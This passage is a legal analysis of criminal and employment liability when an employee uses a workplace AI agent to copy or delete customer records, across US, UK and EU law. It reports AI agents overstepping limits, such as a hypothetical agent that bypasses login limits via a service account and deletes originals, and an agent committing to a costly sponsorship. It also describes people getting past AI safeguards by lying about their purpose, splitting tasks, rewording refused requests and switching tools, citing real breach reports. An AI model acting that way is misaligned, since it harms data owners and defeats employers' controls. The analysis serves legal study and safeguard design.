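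Permission to delete some records does not extend to deleting them all. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages sent to disrupt its systems. An English court would probably find that an order to destroy all 8,000 of Dana's working records similarly exceeded any permission to delete some of them.

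Section 3 covers recklessness, so it applies to more conduct by current employees than the American offences do. If Dana knows that she isn't allowed to make bulk changes and that one might corrupt the database, but still tells the agent to merge thousands of customer records, she could be guilty in England even if she didn't want to damage anything. She normally wouldn't be guilty under the CFAA. An employee who honestly believes she is allowed to tidy a folder doesn't commit the section 3 offence, because she doesn't know that the act is unauthorized.

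Section 3ZA covers the most serious cases. It applies when an unauthorized act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or its national security, and the person intends that damage or is reckless about it. Human welfare includes life and health, supplies of food, energy and money, communications, transport and health services. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act endangers life, health or national security. An insider who had an agent wipe a hospital's treatment records could be guilty under this section. The act need not be the only or main cause of the damage, so badly chosen permissions on the service account would not excuse the insider.

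Prosecutors have rarely used section 3ZA. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that the case against Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, who attacked Transport for London's network, produced only the second conviction under it. Each received five and a half years in July 2026. The first conviction was of an insider at GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency, who had taken top-secret files home. Copying data can therefore be enough under section 3ZA if the data is dangerous enough, which a customer list would not be.

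### Obtaining personal data without consent

Dana would probably have committed an offence under section 170 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, however a court treated the 8,000 records under the 1990 Act. Section 170 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller (the organisation that decides how and why the data is used, here her employer). The offence does not depend on how she reached the records, so it can cover all 40,000 if they identify living people.

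It is also an offence to keep such data without the controller's consent, even if the person first obtained it lawfully. If an employee asks an agent for a small backup, finds that it has mistakenly copied the entire customer database and decides to keep the copy, she may be guilty from that point on. Selling unlawfully obtained data, or offering it for sale, is a further offence.

The defendant has to prove any defence. The Act provides six, which cover a person who:

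- needed to act to prevent or detect crime;
- acted under a legal duty or power, or a court order;
- was justified in the public interest in the particular circumstances;
- reasonably believed that they had a legal right to act;
- reasonably believed that the controller would have consented if it had known the circumstances;
- acted with a view to publishing journalistic, academic, artistic or literary material, and reasonably believed that this was in the public interest.

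An employee who copied records to expose a fraud could rely on the public-interest defence. A colleague who asked the agent for "our largest customers" and received a few records outside his permissions could reasonably think the company would have agreed. Dana could not plausibly claim that the company would have agreed to her sending herself the whole database before joining a competitor.

According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Data Protection Act 2018*, prosecutors mostly used the earlier version of the section 170 offence against people who looked at health and financial records without a legitimate reason. Section 170 is easier to prove than section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 because recklessness is enough, but the only penalty is a fine.

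### Reform of the 1990 Act

The government plans to change the 1990 Act, but the changes it has described would not alter Dana's position. In February 2026 two MPs proposed adding reviews of the Act to another bill, but withdrew the proposals after ministers gave assurances, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, placed the reform in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

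One proposal is a Cybercrime Risk Order, which could restrict what a suspected offender does before any conviction. Poireault reported in July that the orders were due in late 2027 or early 2028. The other is a defence for security researchers. Recorded Future News' *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans, reports that the defence would cover only about 300 accredited British nationals, and only when they scan internet-facing systems. They would have to carry out the tests personally, and the government had not addressed whether a test by an AI agent would count. The defence would not cover an insider who copied the company's database and claimed to be testing its security.

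### Directive 2013/40/EU

The EU's main instrument is Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems. It requires every member state except Denmark to have certain offences in its national law, and prosecutors charge people under that law. The UK applied the directive before Brexit but is no longer bound by it.

Under Article 3, member states must punish anyone who intentionally accesses all or part of an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the system's owner, nor another person with rights over it, nor national law permits it. The maximum sentence must be at least two years.

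The security requirement helps Dana. She infringed no security measure to reach the 8,000 records. For the other 32,000, prosecutors could argue that the limit on her own login was a security measure and that she used the agent to get around it. She would answer that the agent gave her access through a route the company had left open. The directive does not define "infringing", so national courts have to decide. Its preamble also discourages prosecutions based solely on a breach of a user policy, so a staff rule against copying would help prosecutors less than it would in England.

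Deleting data is a separate offence under Article 5, which does not require that a security measure be breached. The directive therefore covers an insider who intentionally has an agent destroy records without permission, even if she could already edit them.

Member states must also punish incitement and aiding. These rules apply to other people in the case, because a program cannot be an offender whom Dana incites or helps. A manager at the competitor who urged her to bring the records could be guilty of incitement, and a colleague who knowingly lent her a login could be guilty of aiding.

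A company can also be liable if someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allows a subordinate to do so. Dana's employer may have supervised its agent badly, but the benefit requirement protects it because she acted against its interests. The competitor would be at greater risk if Dana had already started work there and a lack of supervision had allowed her to use her old phone app to collect customer records for it. The penalties must include fines, which need not be criminal.

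The directive sets a minimum, so a country may punish access that involves no breach of security. In Germany, section 202a of the Criminal Code still requires one. It applies to anyone who overcomes special protection to access data not intended for them, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. The 8,000 records were intended for Dana's use at work, so the section probably does not cover them. The other records were not intended for her, but it is doubtful whether asking the company's own agent for them overcomes any protection.

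German courts do not require the intruder to have much skill, however. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password he had found in its software. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing the law to protect people who look for security flaws. In Dana's case, German prosecutors would probably find the trade-secrets statute more useful, since it punishes some unlawful copying of secrets to help a competitor.

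### The three systems compared

The table covers the main access offences, with damage offences mentioned only where the required state of mind differs.

| | United States (CFAA) | United Kingdom (1990 Act) | European Union (Directive 2013/40/EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The person must actually access the computer. A preliminary ruling treats the user of an AI agent as that person. | The person must cause a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access. The attempt need not succeed. | The person must enter all or part of a system by infringing a security measure. |
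| **Authorization** | Depends on whether the person may enter that part of the system. A bad purpose is not enough. | Depends on consent to that kind of access, by that person, to that particular data. Workplace rules can set the limits. | Depends on permission from the owner, another right holder or national law. Breach of a user policy alone should not be a crime. |
| **Mental state** | The person must intend the unauthorized access. A current employee who causes damage must normally intend the damage. | The person must know that the access is unauthorized. For damage, recklessness is enough if the person knows that the act is unauthorized. | The person must act intentionally. Someone who does not know that the access is unauthorized should not be liable. |

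## When the agent did not object, was deceived, or warned and then complied

In all three legal systems, prosecutors must prove something about Dana's state of mind, and her exchange with the agent may be their best evidence. The exchange may also help her defense. If the agent complied without comment, or warned her and then complied, her lawyer can ask why she alone should be blamed. Criminal law addressed the basic question long before computers, in cases about people who committed crimes through someone innocent.

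### Acting through something that cannot be guilty

In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, and her five-year-old son later gave it to the baby, who died. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the mother was guilty of murder even though she had not planned for the boy to be involved. *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains that a person who uses an innocent agent commits the offence as a principal offender, not as an accessory to someone else's crime. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) listed the doctrine among the problems in this area of English law. The Commission proposed putting it into statute, but Parliament has not done so.

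*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) applies the same idea to software. If an owner orders a dog to attack somebody, the owner is the offender, and a program's user or programmer could likewise be the offender. In a directed breach, the offender is the user, because the criminal purpose came from her.

A court may not need the doctrine of innocent agency. Someone who shoots a victim commits the killing directly, because the gun is only a tool. If an AI agent is also a tool, as the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant, then Dana copied the records herself. She is the principal offender whether the court treats the AI as a tool or as an innocent agent.

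In US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or another did it directly. The revision notes in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011) refer to committing part of a crime through "an innocent agent or instrumentality", and "instrumentality" describes software well. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that section 2(b) needs only one guilty party, whereas section 2(a), on aiding and abetting, needs two. Prosecutors must show that the defendant deliberately caused the act and had the state of mind that the underlying offence requires. The Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))*, a model jury instruction, treats a defendant who causes an indispensable element of the offence as having committed that element personally.

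Dana's lawyer could make only a weak objection that the agent is not a person. Although courts often describe section 2(b) as covering someone who causes another *person* to act, the statute does not specify who or what must perform the act.

A more serious limit is that Dana's conduct and the agent's must together amount to a complete offence. Section 2(b) therefore can't make copying her 8,000 permitted records a crime under the CFAA. For the other 32,000, prosecutors could argue that she would have committed an offence by logging in to the service account and opening them herself. Her lawyer would answer that the company gave her the agent, not the account's password, and the court would again face the dispute about authorization.

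Some offences apply only to people in a particular position. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Ruffin* (1979), the statute covered only people connected with certain federally funded agencies. The court held that an outsider could be guilty of the offence if he caused an innocent person with that connection to commit the prohibited act. An AI agent holds no such position, so prosecutors would have to show that the insider held the required position herself, as employees often do.

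Many state criminal codes draw on the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), first adopted in 1962. It makes a defendant accountable for causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the act, and it defines "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a company or association. Read literally, the rule excludes software, although a treatise chapter, *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, describes it more broadly as covering an "innocent instrumentality". The gap probably doesn't matter, because a defendant is also guilty of an offence she commits by her own conduct, which includes typing an instruction.

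An AI agent can also involve innocent people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers agents that split a criminal goal into small tasks and hire people who do not know what the tasks are for. In Dana's office, the agent might ask a technician for a higher export limit. A technician who agreed in good faith would be an innocent agent, and Dana could be responsible for what the technician did if she had wanted the AI agent to get round the limit.

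### Why the agent cannot be a co-conspirator

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and the general federal statute requires "two or more persons". Software is not a person, so an agent's reply such as "Sure, I'll help with that" does not create a conspiracy. Federal courts will not even convict someone of conspiring solely with an undercover officer who only pretends to agree. Under the Model Penal Code, only the defendant has to agree sincerely, but there must still be another person. In England, nobody can be guilty of conspiring solely with a child under ten, the age of criminal responsibility.

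The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's reasons for punishing group crime, which are that a group is more likely to succeed and its members are less likely to back out. An AI agent can make success more likely, but it is harder to argue that Dana would feel obliged to the agent to go through with the crime. A legislature might decide that the first reason is enough, but a court cannot easily extend to AI agents a criminal statute that refers to persons.

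This makes little difference to prosecutors if they can charge Dana with the offence itself. The CFAA also covers attempts, so they may be able to charge her even if the agent fails. They can still charge a conspiracy between people, such as Dana and a manager at the competitor who asked her to bring the records.

### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and wilful blindness

The definitions below simplify those of the American Law Institute. Federal and English courts use somewhat different wording, but the distinctions are similar.

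| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, or purpose | It is the person's conscious aim to do the act or cause the result. | Dana wants the records in her own storage. |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result. | She knows that 32,000 records are closed to her. |
| Recklessness | The person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk. | She realises that a bulk change may corrupt the database and orders it anyway. |
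| Negligence | The person should have noticed such a risk but did not. | She fails to notice that the destination is a public folder. |
| Wilful blindness | The person strongly suspects a fact and avoids confirming it. | She suspects that the records are closed to her and hides the agent's access notices. |

Wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, it is enough that a person is aware of a high probability that a fact is true, unless they actually believe it is untrue. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that federal courts also follow in criminal trials, the Supreme Court additionally required deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth, so failing to ask a question is not enough. If Dana tells the agent, "Find whatever customer data would help me in my next job, and don't show me where it came from," the second half of the instruction looks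 like a deliberate step.

The following five versions of Dana's case are invented. They differ only in what she and the agent wrote and what the agent then did.

### The agent raises no objection

Dana types, "Copy all 40,000 customer records to external account 417." The agent replies, "Done. 40,000 records copied."

If investigators can show that Dana typed this, it proves that she wanted every record and chose where to send them. She cannot plausibly call it a slip or an error by the agent. Prosecutors would still need other evidence that she knew 32,000 of the records were off limits, such as a training record or an earlier message denying her own login access to one of those accounts.

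The exchange suggests that the employer had no check on the user's own permissions and no limit on bulk exports. It is weaker evidence against the developer, because companies send data to outside storage for ordinary reasons and nothing in the request identified account 417 as Dana's.

### "It did not object, so I thought it was allowed"

If Dana means by this defence that she thought copying the records was legal, it will nearly always fail. The American Law Institute would excuse a person who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong, such as a court decision or an interpretation by the responsible public body. An office assistant is not a public body, so relying on it would not qualify.

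If she means that she thought her employer allowed it, her defence is much stronger. Under the CFAA, the mistake can show that she did not intend to exceed her permission, and in England that she did not know she lacked it. The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable. In practice, jurors consider how reasonable it was when deciding whether she really held it.

An agent's compliance is poor evidence that a request was proper. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

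The first study had 597 participants. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- About 75% were honest when they had to state what the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose a set of examples for it to learn from.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

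In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same. The researchers argue that people cheat more readily when they don't have to spell out the cheating. A vague prompt is therefore weak evidence of an innocent purpose, and an investigator should read it alongside whatever else the person wrote and did.

In the third study, 390 participants wrote ordinary-language instructions for a human and for a machine. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to AI models. Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%. In a fourth study, about under-reporting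 income for tax, the models complied less often. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of such requests and the models roughly 60% to 95%.

These figures give a rough measure of how strongly compliance suggests that a request was proper. If people and models alike carry out 99% of proper requests, a model that also carries out 95% of dishonest ones is only 1.04 times (99/95) as likely to comply with a proper request as with a dishonest one. If it carries out 60% of dishonest requests, the ratio is 1.65. For people, the ratio is between about 2.5 and 4. A colleague's failure to object is therefore better evidence that a request was proper than a model's, though both are weak evidence.

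The experiments involved pennies rather than company databases, and developers have since replaced the models. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to added warnings against cheating, so newer models were not always better. An expert who wants a rate for Dana's agent should measure it by running variations of her prompt.

Dana's belief also depends on what her employer had told her. If staff training said that the agent "will only show you data you are allowed to see", she could reasonably take its compliance as a sign that she was allowed to see the records. It would help her more if she had asked whether she could export them and the agent had said yes. She would then have a good argument for the access, particularly if the company encouraged staff to use the agent for policy questions. Her argument for taking the records to a competitor would be much weaker, because permission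 to see a record does not normally extend that far, and few sales analysts would think it did.

### She lies about her purpose

The board has not approved a backup, but Dana now writes, "I'm preparing the backup the board approved. Copy all 40,000 records to external account 417." The agent replies, "I'll copy them for the approved backup."

If Dana invented the board decision, her lie is good evidence that she knew her real reason would not be acceptable, because people seldom lie to get something they believe they are allowed to have. The lie also makes it harder for her to argue that the company consented through its software. But investigators first have to prove that she was lying. If her manager had told her about the backup, she may have repeated a false statement in good faith, and she could herself be the manager's innocent agent.

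A lie to a human helper would determine whether the helper was innocent or an accomplice, but software cannot be guilty however much information it has. Dana's lie to the agent matters as evidence against her, and possibly as part of a fraud charge. England's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers a false representation submitted to a machine, with or without human involvement, though prosecutors must also show that she meant to gain money or other property, or to cause a loss of either. In a US fraud case, prosecutors would do better to argue that she deceived the company through its software than that she deceived the software itself.

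The best-known example of lying to an AI agent is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The operators told Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. They also divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published none of the technical traces needed to check it.

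If the account is right, the division of labour did little to reduce the operators' responsibility. They chose the targets and approved the move to active attacks, the use of stolen logins and the final selection of data to take. In its shorter statement of the same title, Anthropic estimates four to six such decisions in each campaign. Each one could help prove what a person knew and wanted. In an insider case, an investigator should likewise look for points where the agent stopped for approval.

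An insider can split up the work just as easily. Dana could ask for 3,000 records at a time and give a plausible reason for each request, so an investigator has to read her requests as a series. Her lies would be harder to detect than the spies' because most of what she says would be true. She is a sales analyst, and sales analysts do need customer data.

The user's lie to the agent affects how much blame the safeguards deserve. A model cannot verify from the text of a request alone whether a board approved a backup. But the employer could have required the agent to check for a matching approval before any large export, and an agent that accepts whatever reason a user gives provides little control. The lie also does not make the service account's permissions more sensible or reduce the customers' losses.

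### It warns her, she insists, and it complies

In the third version, the agent replies, "32,000 of these records are outside your own access, and company policy forbids sending customer data to external accounts. Do you want to continue?" Dana types, "I know. Do it anyway." The agent copies the records.

Her answer is close to ideal evidence for prosecutors because it shows that she read the warning and understood she was exceeding her own access. She could still argue that the company let her past the limit, but she could not plausibly claim that she didn't know it existed.

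Few real exchanges will be this clear. A warning counts as notice only to the extent that the person saw it and it accurately described the actual problem.

A log may record that the software produced a warning but not whether it appeared on the user's screen. Suppose it did appear, at 16:13:00, and she clicked "Continue" at 16:13:02. The warning has 24 words, which an adult would take about six seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so two seconds was not enough time to read it. Clicking without reading may be careless, but it doesn't count as knowing what the warning said unless she avoided the text because she suspected what it said.

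The time also limits what the warning can prove. In the sample log, eight tool calls copied 24,000 records before the click at 16:13:02, and the ninth came just after it. If this was the first warning, it is evidence of what Dana knew while the agent copied the last 16,000 records, but not before.

The employee's responsibility depends partly on how specific the warning was. "This action may violate company policy" gives her very little information, especially if the same sentence appears before every export. An employee who has clicked past it for 50 legitimate exports has learned to ignore it. Ignoring a warning that gives the number of records and the rule at issue is much harder to excuse.

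If Dana was entitled to all 40,000 records, the agent's mistaken warning would not make her access unauthorized, because the employer decides who has permission. Her reply to the warning might still show that she thought she was breaking the rules. In theory that could support a charge of attempt, though few prosecutors would want to bring it.

A correct warning also reflects badly on the employer and the developer, because the software identified the problem but someone had designed it to ask the person causing the problem whether to go ahead. Sending the question to Dana's manager would clearly have been better. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective safeguard in their tests was an explicit ban on the specific misconduct, added at the end of the user's prompt, but they thought it would be hard to do this for every kind of misconduct. An employer with one valuable database needs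 only a few such bans, although a limit in the database itself would be more dependable than any prompt.

The Mexican government breach followed a similar pattern on a far larger scale. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* cites a report by the security company Gambit that attackers entered nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), conversations recovered by Gambit show that the attacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty, a reward for finding security flaws, and asked it to delete logs. Claude objected that instructions about "deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed plan, and Claude went on to run thousands of commands, though it still refused some requests.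 Anthropic said it had banned the accounts. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that attackers had entered its systems.

Gambit's later technical report, as summarised in VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, counts 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands run by the AI, or almost five commands per prompt. These figures do not show how often Claude refused, so they do not give a compliance rate.

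Warnings matter more in Dana's case than in this one, because an insider starts with some permission and a warning may be the first clear statement of where it ends. The attacker here was an outsider who had no permission to enter any of these systems and did not need a warning to know it. Investigators may also be unable to identify an attacker from conversations that reveal what the attacker wanted. Gambit had extensive conversations of this kind but did not attribute the attack to any particular group.

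### It refuses, and she tries elsewhere

In the fourth version, the agent replies, "I can't send customer records to an account outside the company." Dana rewords the request twice and gets the same answer, so she uploads the data to a different AI tool that does what she asks. She could instead have asked the second tool only for advice and copied the data herself, much as prosecutors allege that Muneeb Akhter sought help with clearing logs.

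A refusal gives her notice, as a warning does, and her persistence shows determination. But people often rephrase refused requests because AI agents sometimes refuse harmless ones, so it matters what she changed. If she cut the request to ten records, or asked for totals instead of names, she may have been trying to comply. If she asked for the same 40,000 records and changed only the reason, from "my files" to "an audit" to "a backup", that is strong evidence against her.

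She might be guilty even if every tool refused. In England, the section 1 offence does not require the access to succeed, so she may already have committed it by the time a tool refuses. In the United States, prosecutors would have to charge an attempt, which requires intent and a substantial step towards the offence. Sending a complete instruction to an agent that could have carried it out is probably a substantial step.

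Suppose the insider gives up after the agent's first refusal. The Model Penal Code has a defence for people who completely and voluntarily abandon an attempt, but stopping because the crime has become harder does not count as voluntary. An employer may reasonably be more lenient with someone who asked once and accepted the refusal.

The first agent's safeguard worked to the extent that it refused three attempts to export the customer database. But if the refusals only went into a log that nobody read, the employer lost its best chance to stop her. The developer of the second tool may have had far less information, because the tool received a file from a user with no sign of whose file it was.

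ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reports that the Mexican attacker also switched to ChatGPT for guidance when Claude stopped answering certain requests. OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the attempts it identified, while Gambit said that ChatGPT had provided useful information. An investigator who has only one company's records may see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the attempt ended there. Dana's employer should check her browser history and network logs for use of other AI tools after the last refusal.

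### It does more than she asked

In the last version, Dana types, "Copy my customer records to account 417." The agent replies, "Your login doesn't allow bulk exports, so I used the service account. I copied all 40,000 records and deleted the originals to free up space."

Her use of "my" suggests that she wanted only the 8,000 records she worked with, so the exchange does not show that she intended to get the other 32,000 or to delete anything. A current employee who didn't intend the extra access or the damage would normally have a good defence under the CFAA. In England, she could rely on not having known about the unauthorized access when she sent the prompt. None of this excuses her for deliberately taking the 8,000 records, which would certainly concern her employer and could still amount to theft of trade secrets.

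Agents sometimes exceed their instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao's test is to find the point where the agent's actions departed from what the user had authorized. Heyneman had authorized it to contact people, but not to buy a sponsorship.

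That test depends on the goal having limits. In Mexico, according to a *Dark Reading* report cited by VPNCentral, an AI system allegedly went beyond checking a set of stolen logins and began trying other ways in. This exceeded what the attacker had asked for at that moment but served the attacker's wider aim. If Dana had written, "Get me as much customer data as you can, however you can," she could hardly complain that the agent got too much. Under the American Law Institute's definition of purpose, a person acts purposely with respect to a fact, such as a record being off limits, even if she merely hopes it is true.

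Where an offence requires the defendant to cause a result purposely or knowingly, the Model Penal Code also allows an unplanned result to count if it is the same kind of harm as the planned one and not too remote or accidental. An insider who ordered the destruction of 8,000 records could therefore be guilty of destroying all 40,000. Dana, however, wanted to copy records, and deleting them is a different kind of harm.

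Her position changes once she reads the agent's reply, because she then knows what it did. If she reports the mistake and returns the records, her account becomes much more believable, though she would still have to explain the original request. If she opens the extra records or offers them to the competitor, those are new acts done with full knowledge. Kolt notes that a principal can become liable for a legal agent's wrongful act by approving it afterwards, which is called ratification. He treats this as a guide for AI agents, not as law that applies to them directly. Criminal law generally doesn't punish later approval of an earlier act, so prosecutors would focus on what she did with the records after reading the reply. In the UK, that includes keeping them.

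This version raises the most serious questions about the safeguards. The employer had given the service account permission to delete records, which a sales assistant rarely needs. The agent also treated a limit on Dana's login as an obstacle to get around, and its developer would have to explain why it did not stop and ask.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some machines would do harm for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine when they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

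The argument has little force when a person directs the breach. Dana could not have predicted the agent's 14 tool calls, but she did not need to, because she chose the result they produced. The mother in *R v Michael* was guilty of murder even though she did not foresee that a five-year-old would give her baby the poison.

This argument has more force when the agent goes further than anyone asked. If Dana had no reason to expect the deletion, blaming her for it would be unfair. One reply is that people can be at fault for using an unpredictable tool. Someone who knows that an agent has deleted files before, and still gives it access to the only copy of a database, is at least careless. Yao discusses a related argument that developers can foresee this kind of failure even if they can't foresee each instance. He accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but it does not determine how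 to divide the fault between several parties.

Criminal law also deliberately leaves some harm unpunished. If nobody intended the deletion, knew of it or took an unjustified risk, an acquittal is the right result. Civil law can sometimes still make a person or company pay compensation without proof of fault. Legislators have begun to restrict the defence that the machine acted alone. Yao reports that California's AB 316 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

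A small gap remains because an agent could destroy records even though its user gave a sensible instruction, the employer had set narrow permissions and the developer had tested it well. If no rule imposed liability without fault, the people who lost their data would bear the loss, as victims sometimes do after an unforeseeable mechanical failure. Dana's case is very different, even in the last version, because she was already taking records she had no right to take.

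## Disciplining the employee

Dana's employer can decide whether she keeps her job without waiting for a prosecutor. Even if a jury acquitted her because it was not sure who typed the prompt, the company could still dismiss her fairly on the same logs.

A criminal conviction can mean prison, so the law accepts that some guilty people will go free to protect innocent ones. Dismissal is less severe because it only ends a contract, though it can also ruin a career. Employers also have fewer ways to investigate, since they cannot search Dana's home or make a witness testify. If they had to meet the criminal standard, they would often have to let someone keep handling customer records despite having good reason to think that person had copied them.

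*British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the case behind the UK test, shows how little evidence an employer may need to dismiss someone fairly. The store dismissed Miss Burchell for alleged dishonesty over staff purchases. Its evidence was a suspicious pattern of signed dockets, a vague accusation from a colleague, and her admission that she knew this colleague was getting sunglasses too cheaply. The first tribunal weighed the evidence for itself and found the dismissal unfair. On appeal, Mr Justice Arnold held that it should have asked only whether a reasonable management could have believed, on this material, that she was guilty.

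Tribunals have sometimes found this hard to accept. A bank dismissed Mr Madden, an employee it suspected of involvement in the theft of customers' debit cards, and a tribunal awarded him £12,770. The Employment Appeal Tribunal recorded the bank's argument that the tribunal had in effect demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt and substituted its own view for the employer's. The Court of Appeal ruled for the bank in 2000.

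An innocent employee therefore has less protection than an innocent defendant, and most of that protection comes from the employer's procedure.

### At-will, just-cause and UK dismissals

A US employer that can dismiss Dana at will still has reason to investigate. If she claims that the real motive was discrimination or retaliation, a jury will want to know whether the company honestly believed she took the records. Montana requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period, and some employers promise it in a contract or handbook. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), California's Supreme Court set a standard close to the *Burchell* test for employers bound by such a promise. The employer must reach a reasoned conclusion in good faith, after an appropriate investigation in which the employee can respond.

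Union contracts usually require just cause for discipline, and an arbitrator decides whether the employer had it. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that arbitrator Shianne Scott ruled against Kaiser Permanente, which had dismissed a pharmacy technician after an inadequate investigation. The company had relied mainly on hearsay from people it did not identify and had not told the technician exactly what he was accused of doing. The standard of proof varies. In another 2026 case, according to Bloomberg Law, Scott required "clear and convincing" evidence that an employee had abused sick leave. Bloomberg Law also reports that arbitrator Lee Hornberger accepted a preponderance of the evidence for an alleged threat of violence.

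Many US public employees have a constitutional right to a hearing before dismissal. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a public employee who can be dismissed only for cause must first receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply. This hearing can be brief if a fuller one follows after dismissal.

In the UK, the employer has to prove its reason for dismissing. In *Snows Motor Group v Palmerino* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal warned tribunals not to read *Burchell* as putting the burden of proof on the employer for everything else. Once the employer has proved its reason, the tribunal asks whether the investigation and the dismissal were within the range of what a reasonable employer might have done, so two employers could treat Dana differently and both act fairly.

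More employees will be able to bring these claims from 1 January 2027, when the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months and the cap on the compensatory award ends, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. The law firm Covington (2026) gives the current cap as £123,543. Contractors who are not employees generally cannot bring these claims, so their position depends mainly on their contract.

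### From the rule to the appeal

The employer should first identify the rule Dana broke and how she knew about it. A Beijing insurance company dismissed Ms Wu, a member of its legal staff, for uploading a spreadsheet to an outside AI platform to help her make a presentation. According to 胡's *China Youth Daily* report *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* (2026), the company had confidentiality rules but had never banned outside AI tools or trained staff to use them. It also failed to prove that the spreadsheet was a core secret or that the upload had caused harm. The court ordered the company to take her back, and the company lost its appeal, according to 央视新闻's *法治在线丨把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了* (2026). In the same report, Ms Wu says her managers had repeatedly recommended AI tools.

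Dana could not rely much on that case, because nobody needs a rule about AI to know that a company's customer database does not belong in private storage. The employer should still produce the policy she signed and her training record. A warning from the agent also helps to prove that she knew, if she read it.

The next step is to suspend Dana if she could otherwise interfere with the evidence. The UK's main guidance is the *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) from Acas, the public body that helps resolve workplace disputes. A tribunal can change compensation by up to 25% if either side unreasonably fails to follow it. Under the code, a paid suspension should be as short as possible, and the employer should make clear that it is not a punishment. Acas (2026) consulted on a new version that would limit suspension to particular circumstances, and the law firm HSF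 Kramer expects it to take effect in 2027. Some US public employers can suspend without pay. NYPPL's *Judicial review of an arbitration award* (2026) describes one in New York that did so before serving its disciplinary charges. Because Dana may have done nothing wrong, cutting off her system access immediately is easier to justify than stopping her pay.

Before the disciplinary meeting, the employer should give Dana the logs it relies on, including the prompt, the agent's replies, all 14 tool calls and the evidence that the storage was hers. A manager's summary is not enough, because it could leave out details she might notice in the logs, such as a session that began while she was in a meeting or three entries that lack a session number. The employer can redact colleagues' names and customers' details if they do not affect the case.

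The employer should not leave the assessment of that evidence to another AI. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that relying on generative AI to judge guilt can undermine the fairness of a dismissal, and that a tribunal may well require the employer to disclose managers' prompts and the software's output.

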